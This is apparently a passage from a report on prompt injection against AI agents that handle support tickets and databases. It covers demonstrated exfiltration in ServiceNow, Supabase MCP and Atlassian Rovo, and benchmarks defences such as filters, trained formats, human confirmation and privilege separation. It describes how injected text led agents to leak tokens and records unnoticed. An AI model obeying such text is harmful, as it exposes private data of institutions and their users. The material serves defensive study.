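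| Override of execution mode | Off | If on, one autonomous tool makes all of that agent's tools autonomous | Leave it off |

The first three settings let the categorizing agent reach the record agent, and all three are defaults. AppOmni states that such attacks also require fully autonomous tools, which run without approval, but it does not list autonomy among the defaults. A customer who had kept the standard teams but made the record agent's tools supervised would have had a chance to stop the copying. The administrator, who had asked only for help with one ticket, would have seen a request to read another ticket or rewrite a description.

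AppOmni's advice to supervise tools that only read records seems hard to follow, because an administrator would have to approve almost every step in answering an ordinary question. Separating agents into teams is less inconvenient. AppOmni acknowledges that this does not prevent injection, but it limits the damage to what the agents in one team can do. A categorizing agent alone in its team could still misclassify a ticket, but it could not call on a record agent.

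### A customer's message in a developer's database

Developers can connect an AI assistant to a Supabase database through a server that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to other software. In July 2025, the company General Analysis showed how a customer's support ticket could expose the contents of the database when a single assistant connected this way had a very powerful account.

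Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* describes three levels of access in the demonstration. A customer could use a public form to create a ticket and add messages to it. A support employee could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. Row-level security, a set of database rules that decide which records each account may see, enforced the customer's limits. The developer used Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI assistant. The assistant connected through an account called "service_role", which is exempt from row-level security.

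The developer asked the assistant to list the latest support tickets, one of which contained injected text. The assistant then ran two more database commands, one to read a private table of integration tokens and one to add everything it had found to the ticket as a new message. The customer could then see the tokens by reloading the page. Programs use these tokens like passwords to connect to other services, so anyone who steals them may be able to get into those services too.

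The support employee's job was to read customers' messages, and their account was reasonably safe for that. An assistant working under it could not have leaked the tokens, because the account had no access to them. The tokens leaked because somebody with far more access looked at the same messages for convenience. An institution could repeat this mistake if its database administrator used an assistant to look into a complaint about a form.

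Supabase and its critics described the role of row-level security differently. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes General Analysis's statement that the assistant's account bypasses all row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) counters that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced, but accepts that an MCP server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. These statements are compatible because the rules worked for every account they covered, and the developer's account was exempt by design.

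Database records other than tickets also contain text from outsiders. In a discussion of the demonstration on the forum Hacker News, one participant, saurik, called the tickets a red herring because the whole database is full of user data. Any legitimate query could return injected text, for example from the second line of somebody's postal address. In school records too, an administrator who avoids the absence notes may still retrieve a list of addresses or emergency contacts that contains text a parent wrote.

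General Analysis used an example support desk, not a real company's. Pomerium, which sells a gateway for controlling such connections, calls the case an "incident" and a "data leak". But Supabase wrote in September 2025 that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

### The record as an exit for data

In both demonstrations, the attacker collected the data from the same record where they had written the injected text. This works only if the agent can read data that the attacker cannot, and can write to a record that the attacker can read afterwards. Support tickets are well suited to this because they are designed for two parties to exchange messages.

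Most of the defences in the Salesforce and Microsoft cases would not prevent this kind of leak. Trusted URLs and content security policies check web addresses, but the agent did not need one here. It also sent no email, so a confirmation step for email would not apply. Software that inspects outgoing traffic might not detect the leak, since the agent moved the data between two tables in the same system. The attacker then read the data by opening their own ticket on the normal website, with an account entitled to see it.

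Willison's trifecta still describes the problem if "a way to send data out" includes writing to any field that an outsider can read. Even without access to email, the fictional school's assistant can show one family another family's data if it can add comments to a pupil's record and parents can see those comments. Canvas's IgniteAI Agent might leak data even if it can message only students, since the recipient could be the student who planted the text.

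Willison points out that the Supabase MCP server supplied all three parts of the trifecta by itself, whereas most attacks of this kind require a user to have combined several servers. He adds that read-only mode, in which the assistant cannot change the database, removes the route for getting data out. Supabase is more cautious, warning that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode because the model may still output sensitive data.

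Both assessments are reasonable. In read-only mode, the tokens could appear on the developer's screen but not in the customer's ticket. The attacker would need another way to retrieve them, such as an image that the developer's program loads automatically or a second tool connected to the same assistant. Read-only mode therefore stops the demonstrated attack, but its value against other attacks depends on what else the assistant can do.

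Many institutions also want an assistant that can write as well as read. A help-desk agent that categorizes tickets has to save the category. Letting it choose from a fixed list would be much safer than letting it edit a description, because a choice from ten categories cannot contain the text of a confidential ticket. There is no equally simple solution for an agent that drafts replies to customers, since it has to write free text for them to read.

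This kind of leak leaves evidence in the record. In the Supabase demonstration, the stolen tokens appeared in the ticket as a new message, where a support employee could have noticed them. In Costello's example, the agent wrote the copied text to the description field that held the injected text, presumably replacing it. An institution that searches only its current tickets for injected text could miss such a case, so it would also have to search their change history.

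### Supabase's response

In the Hacker News discussion, a Supabase engineer wrote that the company had made three changes a few weeks earlier. It had updated its documentation to encourage read-only mode, had its server wrap database results in text that discouraged models from following commands inside them, and added tests to check that the attack did not work on less capable models. He said the published attacks stopped working after these changes, even with a weaker model such as Claude Haiku 3.5, but he called the changes mitigations and prompt injection a generally unsolved problem.

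He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's process for reporting vulnerabilities or answered its messages. Such processes give a company time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. Another participant objected that the only listed way to report a flaw to Supabase was through HackerOne, a company that manages such reports, and said he found HackerOne's terms onerous. A third asked whether the process mattered much when the fix was to instruct the model more firmly and add warnings to the documentation.

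The complaint is fair in principle, since researchers cannot know in advance how quickly a vendor could help. But publication probably did little additional harm in this case. Supabase had already made its changes by the time of the discussion, the underlying weakness was already public, and no available fix would have removed it.

By September 2025, Supabase had become more pessimistic about its own protections. Its article reports that wrapping the results and experimenting with classifiers that look for dangerous content reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. The author at first disputed how General Analysis had set up the server, but then realized that many people who build software with AI work directly on the database that serves their customers, with no separate test version and no security team. The article's rule is therefore never to connect AI agents directly to production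 data (the real data of a running service).

Supabase repeats the rule in its documentation, which by May 2026 used a support ticket as its example of prompt injection. It advises developers who must connect to real data to use read-only mode and limit the assistant to one project and the tools it needs. It also advises them to keep manual approval on and check the details of each command before allowing it. The documentation calls the wrapping of database results "not foolproof". The September article warns that approval can fail too, because people get tired of reading requests and may miss part of a command that does not fit on the screen.

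The main rule suits developers, who can build and test an application with made-up customer data. It does not help a school administrator who wants to know which pupils were absent last week, because only the real records contain the answer. Supabase's other advice, to use read-only access and fewer tools, is more relevant to such users, although Supabase presents it as second best.

### Atlassian's Rovo and the web-search switch

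Atlassian sells Jira, which teams use to track tasks and support requests, and Confluence, which they use to write internal documents. Its assistant, Rovo, can search both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published on 5 August 2026, reports that injected text could make Rovo send the contents of Jira and Confluence to an outside server.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, a user uploaded a file containing hidden injected text and asked Rovo to organize some Jira tickets. Rovo searched Jira and Confluence, added text from the tickets and documents to the address of the attacker's website, and opened that address with a tool for retrieving pages. The user did not have to approve the request, and anyone who reopened the conversation later saw only sensible suggestions for the tickets. PromptArmor names support tickets as another possible source of injected text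 but did not test one in its published example.

Tal describes a related attack in which the text did arrive in a Jira ticket. The attacker emails a support team, whose software turns the email into a ticket. When a developer's assistant in Cursor reads the ticket through an MCP server, the text directs it to collect login tokens from the developer. As with Supabase, the person at risk is a developer who uses a programming tool to read a customer's message.

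Administrators can switch off web search in Rovo for their whole organization, but this did not stop PromptArmor's attack. The switch disabled searching but not the tool that opens search results, and that tool would also open a web address that the agent had composed itself. The Hacker News (2026) found that Atlassian's documentation does not specify whether the switch covers such requests, and notes that nobody has independently reproduced this part of PromptArmor's finding.

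The Hacker News doubts PromptArmor's term "zero-click", because the victim has to upload the file and, as with EchoLeak, ask for something. PromptArmor's narrower claim, that the step that sends the data needs no approval, is better supported. The attack could reach only data that the victim could already open, though for a senior employee that may be most of the company's tickets and documents.

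Atlassian did not say whether it considered this a flaw. PromptArmor reported it on 23 May 2026, and Atlassian thanked it and gave it a case number but did not answer its messages in June and July. On 8 August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix. Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw on 8 July that let a link place an attacker's text directly in Rovo's chat, but it is unclear from either disclosure whether that fix affected injected text in files. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with its own prepared file and server, and there was no report of the attack being used against a real organization.

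### Default or defect

ServiceNow told Costello that its agents had behaved as intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings. He added that organizations that had not examined their settings closely were probably already at risk.

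Whether ServiceNow calls a problem a defect affects how customers can fix it. AppOmni's research also led to the discovery of a separate vulnerability in ServiceNow's AI software, which ServiceNow did treat as a defect. According to CyberScoop, ServiceNow supplied patches, and customers could look up which version they needed, such as 5.1.18 or later in one series of the agent software. But each customer has to review its own agents, teams and tools to deal with the default settings, and customers who have never heard of agent discovery have no reason to do so.

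ServiceNow has a reasonable case, because customers may want agent discovery and can restrict it, and the attack failed when the relevant tools were supervised. Costello's warning also seems too broad, since an organization can neglect the team settings and still have approval steps that prevent the attack. But "works as intended" is true only of the system's individual parts. No customer intends for a person without access to a ticket to receive its contents, and ServiceNow's software grouped the agents without the customer choosing to.

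General Analysis named Supabase in its headline, but one of its founders wrote on Hacker News that the problem was technically not the responsibility of Supabase's MCP server. He blamed the combination of untrusted text in the prompt, models that cannot distinguish instructions from data, and too much access for Cursor. Other commenters disagreed and argued that a company that provides access to a database must also prevent unauthorized use of that access. General Analysis was developing protections for MCP users at the time, so it stood to benefit commercially if the problem extended beyond one vendor.

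Access is the easiest of his three causes to change. Customers can reduce it themselves, but vendors are better placed to do so because a safer default protects people who never open the settings. After PipeLeak, Salesforce made confirmation the default for emails, although it had called the leak specific to the customer's configuration. The published accounts of ServiceNow's response mention new documentation but no change to the three defaults that let agents find one another. Supabase recommends read-only mode for real data, but according to its May 2026 documentation, developers still had to turn it on.

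## Filters, model training and human confirmation

Even an institution that limits its assistant's access will usually want the assistant to read what outsiders write and take action in response. Several defences try to keep the model from following instructions in that text. A classifier flags suspicious text, and a filter deletes it. Special formatting marks outsiders' text as data, and training teaches the model to disregard instructions in it. Many vendors also have a person approve the assistant's actions.

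Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers, filters and formatting on the same tasks in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in which an agent uses tools and some tool outputs contain injected text. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table shows how often the most successful attack worked against each defence, and how many tasks the agent completed without an attack.

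| Defence | Type | Success of the best attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.5% | 81.4% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | 35.7% | 71.1% |
| DataSentinel | Classifier | 36.7% | 36.6% |
| Spotlighting | Formatting | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| Sandwich prompting | Formatting | 21.8% | 82.5% |
| PromptArmor | Filter | 2.5% | 72.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 1.2% | 79.4% |

The PromptArmor in the table is a research method that shares its name with the security company.

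### Classifiers that flag injected text

A classifier, like the guard models that screened exam answers, labels a text as containing an injection or not. When it flags a text, the surrounding software withholds the text, refuses to answer or alerts somebody.

PromptGuard, a small model from Meta, returns a probability. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be easily misled, and gives it the text along with an instruction to repeat a certain code. If the model fails to repeat the code, something in the text has probably interfered. This makes DataSentinel sensitive, but on AgentDojo it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as before.

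On another benchmark, InjecAgent, PromptGuard cut the success rate of attacks containing a conspicuous stock phrase from 38.6% to 0.1%, but it cut the rate for attacks written as plain requests only from 34.4% to 33.8%. This suggests that such a classifier learns mainly to recognize conspicuous wording. A stricter classifier would also flag genuine notes, since parents make plain requests too.

Safeguards built for a particular product can do better. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an attacker that combined many known techniques. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. These rates are per attempt, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* attributes the improvement to better classifiers and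 methods of intervening. Anthropic's chart covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the safeguards interrupted legitimate work.

A flag also has to stop something. In ShareLeak, the agent sent the data although a safety mechanism had flagged its request.

### Filters that remove it

DataFilter takes the user's request and the retrieved text, and returns the text without the parts it classifies as injected. The main model receives only this cleaned version.

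To train the filter, Wang and colleagues took about 19,000 public examples, each with an instruction and some data, and inserted material from one example into the data of another. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters to return the original data. They also included untouched examples so the filter would learn to leave harmless text alone.

The filter needs the user's request because many commands in ordinary text are harmless, such as the items in an emailed to-do list. A filter that the researchers trained without the request stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark, but it did so by deleting whatever looked like an instruction, including sentences the user needed.

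Averaged over several benchmarks, DataFilter reduced the attack success rate from over 40% to about 2%, while ordinary performance fell by about 1%. It added less than 0.6 seconds and a twentieth of a cent to each task. It also handles structured data field by field, so the result keeps its format, which suits record systems.

A filter may delete something important to a school. Suppose a parent writes that Anna has a cold and adds, "Do not let her father collect her." That instruction is the most important sentence in the note, but if the administrator has asked only for a list of last week's absences, a filter could reasonably remove it as irrelevant, and the administrator would not know it had been there. If the administrator asks the assistant to handle parents' requests, the filter has to keep them and may keep a hostile request too. Filtering is therefore safest when the question is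 narrow and the original note stays easy to open.

### Marking text as data

Formatting defenses leave the text complete and are meant to change how the model reads it. The version of spotlighting that Wang and colleagues tested puts markers around each tool output and tells the model to ignore instructions between them. Sandwich prompting repeats the user's request after the tool output. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft uses spotlighting in its products, together with a detection service called Prompt Shields.

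These methods need no training and take almost no effort to add. Sandwich prompting also helped slightly with ordinary work, because the reminder kept the agent on its task. But the best attacks still succeeded about a fifth of the time against sandwich prompting and a third of the time against spotlighting. This may be because the models often relied on a passage's wording and gave its label little weight, as Ye and colleagues found in the models they probed. Newer models may follow markers better, and Supabase had some success with wrapping its database results. Marking is worth doing because it takes so little effort, but it does not justify giving an assistant more access.

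### Training a model to rank its sources

Markers should work better if the model has learned what they mean. In October 2026, IBM researchers published results for a format called LLMON, which they trained two small models to use. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The software puts every instruction, document and tool result into its own labelled block. Another block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should treat everything else as material to read, however it is phrased. Six reserved tokens mark the boundaries between blocks. Ordinary text cannot produce these tokens, so a parent cannot end a data block early by typing something into a form.

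The format would achieve little if the model ignored it, so the researchers trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.4 million examples. Some contained up to three extra instructions that the model was not supposed to follow, and the correct answer was the same as without them. Another 130,000 had a hostile instruction inside the data. Further training rewarded good answers in general, and a short final stage used about 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses to tool results that contained injected instructions.

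On a benchmark of injections in ordinary text, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% for the smaller model and from 96.3% to 0.02% for the larger, compared with the same models trained in the conventional way. On a benchmark of injections in an agent's tool outputs, it fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger. The smaller model's average score on ordinary abilities did not change, but the larger model's fell from 74.2 to 72.8, with the biggest loss in mathematics, from 84.1 to 79.6. The format also makes prompts 7% to 15% longer.

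IBM's security team then attacked both models with a wider range of methods. Indirect injections succeeded about 15% of the time against the smaller model and 20% against the larger. Attacks unlike those in training succeeded 21% and 24% of the time, compared with 10% and 16% for familiar kinds. That difference fits Ye and colleagues' argument that models mainly resist attacks similar to ones they have seen. Both models still followed injections far less often than the conventionally trained models, which followed more than 97% of the same ones. Shbita and colleagues describe the protection as "a learned behavior rather than an enforced guarantee" and recommend it as one layer among several.

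A school cannot train a commercial model, so it depends on the developer for this defence. It also depends on whoever builds the assistant, because the assistant's software has to put each text in the right block. A model trained to follow its instruction block would presumably still have followed the ShareLeak comment, because Copilot Studio put the comment among the agent's instructions.

### Medical records, which a model has to believe in part

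A patient's record contains measurements and other clinicians' opinions, and a doctor relies on both. A model that ignored everything in the record would be useless, but a false opinion can mislead a model that uses the record, even if the opinion contains no command.

In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested this with 591 medical exam questions. They added a passage to each case that argued for a wrong answer. Two of the eight kinds of passage contained instructions to the model. The other six used persuasion, for example by attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists. Persuasion falls outside a strict definition of prompt injection, but a hospital would care about it just as much.

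Without a defence, the passages changed between 22% and 61% of correct answers to the attacker's choice, depending on the system. Several models discussing a case were not consistently safer than one, since they all read the same passage. Delimiters around the record barely helped. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, did only slightly better than a model without that training (48.9% against 52.2%) and made more mistakes on honest cases. Yet when the researchers showed a misled model the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time.

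They built a defence on this observation.

1. A small model labels each sentence as an observation, such as a symptom or test result, or as an interpretation, such as a diagnosis or recommendation.
2. A larger model checks whether any interpretation supports the decision that the system has reached. If none does, the decision stands.
3. Otherwise, the larger model judges each interpretation against the observations and general medical knowledge, without seeing the decision.
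4. The software deletes the interpretations that fail, and the system decides again.

The defence reduced the attack success rate to between 4% and 7% and changed accuracy on honest cases by less than half a percentage point. Attackers who rewrote their text after seeing the system's answers still succeeded in 27% to 35% of cases, compared with 54% to 84% without the defence.

The defence reduces accuracy when a colleague's opinion is right but the model can't confirm it. In one system, accuracy was 89% without any added note, 98% with a correct note, and 93% when the defence had processed that note. On the hardest questions, the corresponding figures were 37%, 83% and 52%, so the defence removed most of the benefit where a correct note helped most. The defence also treats every observation as true, so if an attacker changes a laboratory value, it will use the false value to judge everything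 else.

An absence note can be divided in the same way. "She had a fever" is an observation, and "she should be excused from the exam" is an interpretation. But the parent wrote both, and the school cannot use general knowledge to check whether the child had a fever. The method is better suited to records whose facts come from a more reliable source than their opinions, such as a laboratory or the school's own attendance register.

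### Success rates for current models

Most of the results above come from fixed sets of attacks, but attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many of these methods. In Wang and colleagues' worst-case test, such attackers succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter and at least 93% of the time against each of the four other methods tested.

Developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The figures in the next table come from two VentureBeat articles, the earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 and the later for Opus 4.8, from Digital Applied (2026) for Fable 5, and from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* for Opus 5.

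| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Browser, no safeguards | 1 | 31.5% |
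| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | 1 | 0.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. On Gray Swan's test, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, which came out two months later. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

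According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to indirect injection. If each test case was a single attempt, about one injection in 35 succeeded. The model scored 99.99% against direct attacks, so it remained much more vulnerable to injections in text from outside sources.

These rates depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack while coding, but most attackers succeeded when it operated a screen. A record assistant does neither task, so the closest match is probably the connector test in the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Connectors link a model to outside services. VentureBeat points out that the test covered only attacks OpenAI already knew about. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a study of 14 models and counts tickets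 among the sources of injected text. The method isolates individual variables and uses adaptive attacks. Results broken down by variable would be more useful to a school than a single score, because the school could look for the conditions closest to its own.

Office work may also be harder to protect than older tests suggest. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of long business tasks, includes a successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor believes no other benchmark has achieved one, but it sells security assessments of AI products and so has an interest in finding such attacks.

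### Small success rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a rate of 0.5%, the same as for Opus 4.8 with safeguards, and 200 attempts:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

An attacker would thus have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Two hundred entries are not many for a public web form.

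Real attempts are not independent, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates against that model, now an older one, of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. The formula gives 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred if each has a 4.7% chance of success. The real rates probably rise more slowly because some situations are easy to attack and others very hard, so further attempts in a hard one add little. The formula therefore tends to overestimate the risk when an attacker keeps trying in one place, but it can underestimate the risk if the attacker learns from each failure.

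An institution can partly control the number of attempts. An exam candidate submits one answer, and a parent may write a dozen notes a year, but a public enquiry form accepts any number of entries unless the institution sets a limit. A vendor has to consider all its customers together, because one hostile note at each of 200 schools also amounts to 200 attempts, and these are closer to independent than repeated attempts at one school.

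### Confirmation by a person

Human confirmation can stop a harmful action even if the model has followed the injected text. Salesforce made it the default for its agents' emails after PipeLeak.

Human confirmation does not prevent harm that needs no tool request, such as a leak through an image, a false summary or an inflated grade. It also requires someone to be available to approve the request. When a form starts the agent, as in ShareLeak, there may be no employee at a screen, so an approval step would have to hold the email in a queue until someone reviews it.

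People also become less careful when they have to approve too many requests. Suppose the school's assistant asks for approval 40 times a day, or 7,600 times over 190 school days, and perhaps one of those requests is hostile. By the time it arrives, the administrator has approved thousands of harmless requests and is in the habit of saying yes. Supabase warned of this fatigue. The assistant should therefore ask rarely, reserving requests for actions such as sending data to a new address, changing somebody's privileges or deleting a record.

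The confirmation request should show the actual recipient and data. The software should take these directly from the tool request, because a model that has followed injected text may also describe its action misleadingly. Checking the assistant's final answer is a poor substitute. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with government institutes and AI companies, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing. They succeeded at least once against each of the 13 models.

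Confirmation and filtering can support each other, but an injected request that resembles ordinary office work is more likely to get past both. If a filter misses 2% of attacks and a person overlooks a fifth of the bad requests, the share that gets through is therefore probably higher than the 0.4% found by multiplying the two rates.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed (David C, December 2025). OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining prompt injection* that no fix exists.

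The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 is more encouraging, but it concerns browsers. Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, if the scenarios are independent and representative. The results since December 2025 show that developers can make successful injection much rarer. They do not contradict the centre's position, because no training method described here separates data from commands every time, the way parameterised queries do.

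The acceptable success rate for attacks depends on what a successful attack can do. A school that checks its summaries may accept a 2% risk of a misleading one, but a 2% risk of losing 900 pupils' records is too high. None of these defences limits what the assistant can do once it has followed injected instructions. Designs that separate reading untrusted text from the power to act are meant to provide that limit.

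## Separating the model that reads from the model that acts

Privilege separation divides an AI assistant into a model that reads untrusted text but has no tools, and a model that can use tools but never sees the text. A parent's note can still mislead the model that reads it, but that model cannot search other pupils' records or send email. This protection does not depend on recognizing an attack, so an attacker gains little by rewording the note.

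### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed the first design of this kind for language models. It has three components:

- The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and asks for tools.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Willison assumes that an attacker could take control of it at any moment.
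- The controller is ordinary software, which runs the tools and passes results between the models.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email. The controller stores it under a name such as VAR1 and returns only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, and the controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the privileged model instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. Because the data is passed by reference, as programmers call it, the privileged model can direct the whole job without receiving the text of the email or the summary.

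Willison allows one exception, for tasks where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can check that the answer is on the list and then show it to the privileged model. An attacker can still influence which category the quarantined model picks, but cannot pass text of their own to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model defeats it. The user also reads what the quarantined model writes, and that text might persuade them to copy private data to an outside website.

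Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described another gap. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The quarantined model has to extract the document's name and Bob's address from the meeting notes, and injected text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model then carries out the steps it planned, but sends the document to the attacker.

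### CaMeL: the plan as a program

The DeepMind researchers closed this gap with CaMeL, a system they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison explains the system using the example of a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address. The privileged model writes all of this before anyone opens the email.
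2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs the address, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format, in this case an email address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with who may read it. Bob's address came from an untrusted email, so the address also counts as untrusted.
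5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a short function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call. A policy might always allow the assistant to fetch email, but require the user's approval before it writes to an unknown address.

CaMeL can therefore trace each argument of a tool call to its source, which an undivided assistant cannot do. The file name in Hardy's story could also be traced to its source.

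The design also helps protect pupils' privacy. The privileged model needs to be capable, because it writes programs, but the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the school's own computers. A school could therefore use a commercial model for planning without sending pupils' notes to the company that runs it.

CaMeL's first test results are from 2025, with models that are now old. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that it completed 67% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives 77% with OpenAI's o3, against 84% without a defence. The 67% and 77% figures probably come from different versions of the CaMeL paper. None of the injections that CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but it used almost three times as many tokens as a system without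 a defence.

In a passage that Willison quotes, the researchers write that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved" by this approach, and point out that someone has to write and maintain the policies and that users tire of approving actions.

### Patterns that suit record systems

Some assistants can use a simpler design than CaMeL. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on one principle: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The Dual LLM pattern is one of the six, and CaMeL is an example of another, in which the model writes a program. The table applies the other four to record systems.

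| Pattern | How it works | Possible use | What injected text in a record can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Opening the right report for a member of staff | Nothing, because the model reads no records |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any data | Emailing the week's absences to the head teacher | Change the content of the email |
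| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each record and gives a restricted answer, and the software combines the answers | Sorting notes or screening résumés | Change the answer for its own record |
| Context minimization | The software turns a person's message into a query, then removes the message before a model writes the reply | Answering families' questions | Influence the query, but not directly the wording of the reply |

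One of their case studies is an assistant that answers questions from a database, much like the products that PowerSchool and others sell to schools. In the safer version, the model writes the query and any code for a chart, and the software shows the results directly to the user. No model reads the rows, so injected text in one of them just appears on the screen. But the model can't see from the results that it has answered the wrong question.

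For résumés, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a separate model read each one and fill in fixed entries, such as years of experience, which ordinary software then uses to rank the candidates. A dishonest applicant can still inflate their own entries, but cannot make the system disparage a competitor. Because of the same limit, separating the models offers little protection for AI graders, whose output is already restricted to a mark, since a student who adds text to an exam only wants a higher one.

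### The absence note in a separated assistant

The administrator of the fictional school again asks who was away last week and why. This time, the privileged model sees only the question and a description of the database. It writes a program, which in simplified form might look like this:

```
absences = search_absences(last_week)
for absence in absences:
    reason = read_note(absence.note, choose_from=REASONS)
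    add_to_table(absence.name, absence.date, reason)
show(table)
```

REASONS is a list of six entries: illness, medical appointment, family event, religious holiday, travel and other. The function read_note gives the quarantined model one parent's note and the six entries, and nothing else. The model may return only one of the entries, and the software records "other" if it returns anything different.

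Suppose one note contains a request to email all 900 pupils' records to an outside address. The quarantined model may well try to comply, but it has no email tool and no records beyond that note. It also cannot pass the request on, because it can only choose among six entries, and that choice carries at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, far too little for an address or an instruction. The privileged model could have planned an email, but it finished the program before the interpreter opened the first note, and the program contains no such step. At worst, the wrong reason appears next to the child's name, a result the parent could have achieved more easily by lying.

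A fixed list also discards information. Anna's note, with its warning about her father, would appear in the table only as "illness". The program could also ask the quarantined model whether the note contains anything that staff should read in full, and accept only yes or no. If the answer was yes, the administrator would see a mark beside Anna's name and open the original. A hostile parent could use the mark only to make somebody read a strange note. The model may still overlook an important sentence, so the school should not rely on the mark alone for child protection.

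The administrator may prefer the reasons in words. The quarantined model could then write a sentence about each note, which the interpreter would add to the table without showing it to the privileged model. A hostile parent could then influence a whole sentence on the administrator's screen. The software should display it as plain text, because a browser might otherwise load an image or offer a link, as in the Salesforce and Microsoft attacks. Reading the notes one at a time also limits the damage. If one model summarized all of them together, a single note could distort the summary's account of other children.

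If the administrator also wants the table emailed to the head teacher, the program will include a step that sends the email. That step should take the address from the staff directory, and a policy can block any address that came from a note. A hostile parent could then change one line of the message but not its recipient.

### Two agents and 649 attacks

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) measures how much protection comes from dividing an agent and how much comes from restricting the format of what its parts exchange. The test attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages. Of 22,899 different entries that had succeeded in the contest, 649 (2.83%) still worked against a single agent with a newer model, GPT-5-mini.

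They then tried those 649 attacks against three defences. In the full design, a reader agent could only store a summary, with separate entries for the sender, subject, content and any action items. A second agent could send email but saw only the stored summary.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, structured summary | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents, free-form summary | 2 | 0.31% |
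| Two agents, structured summary | 0 | 0% |

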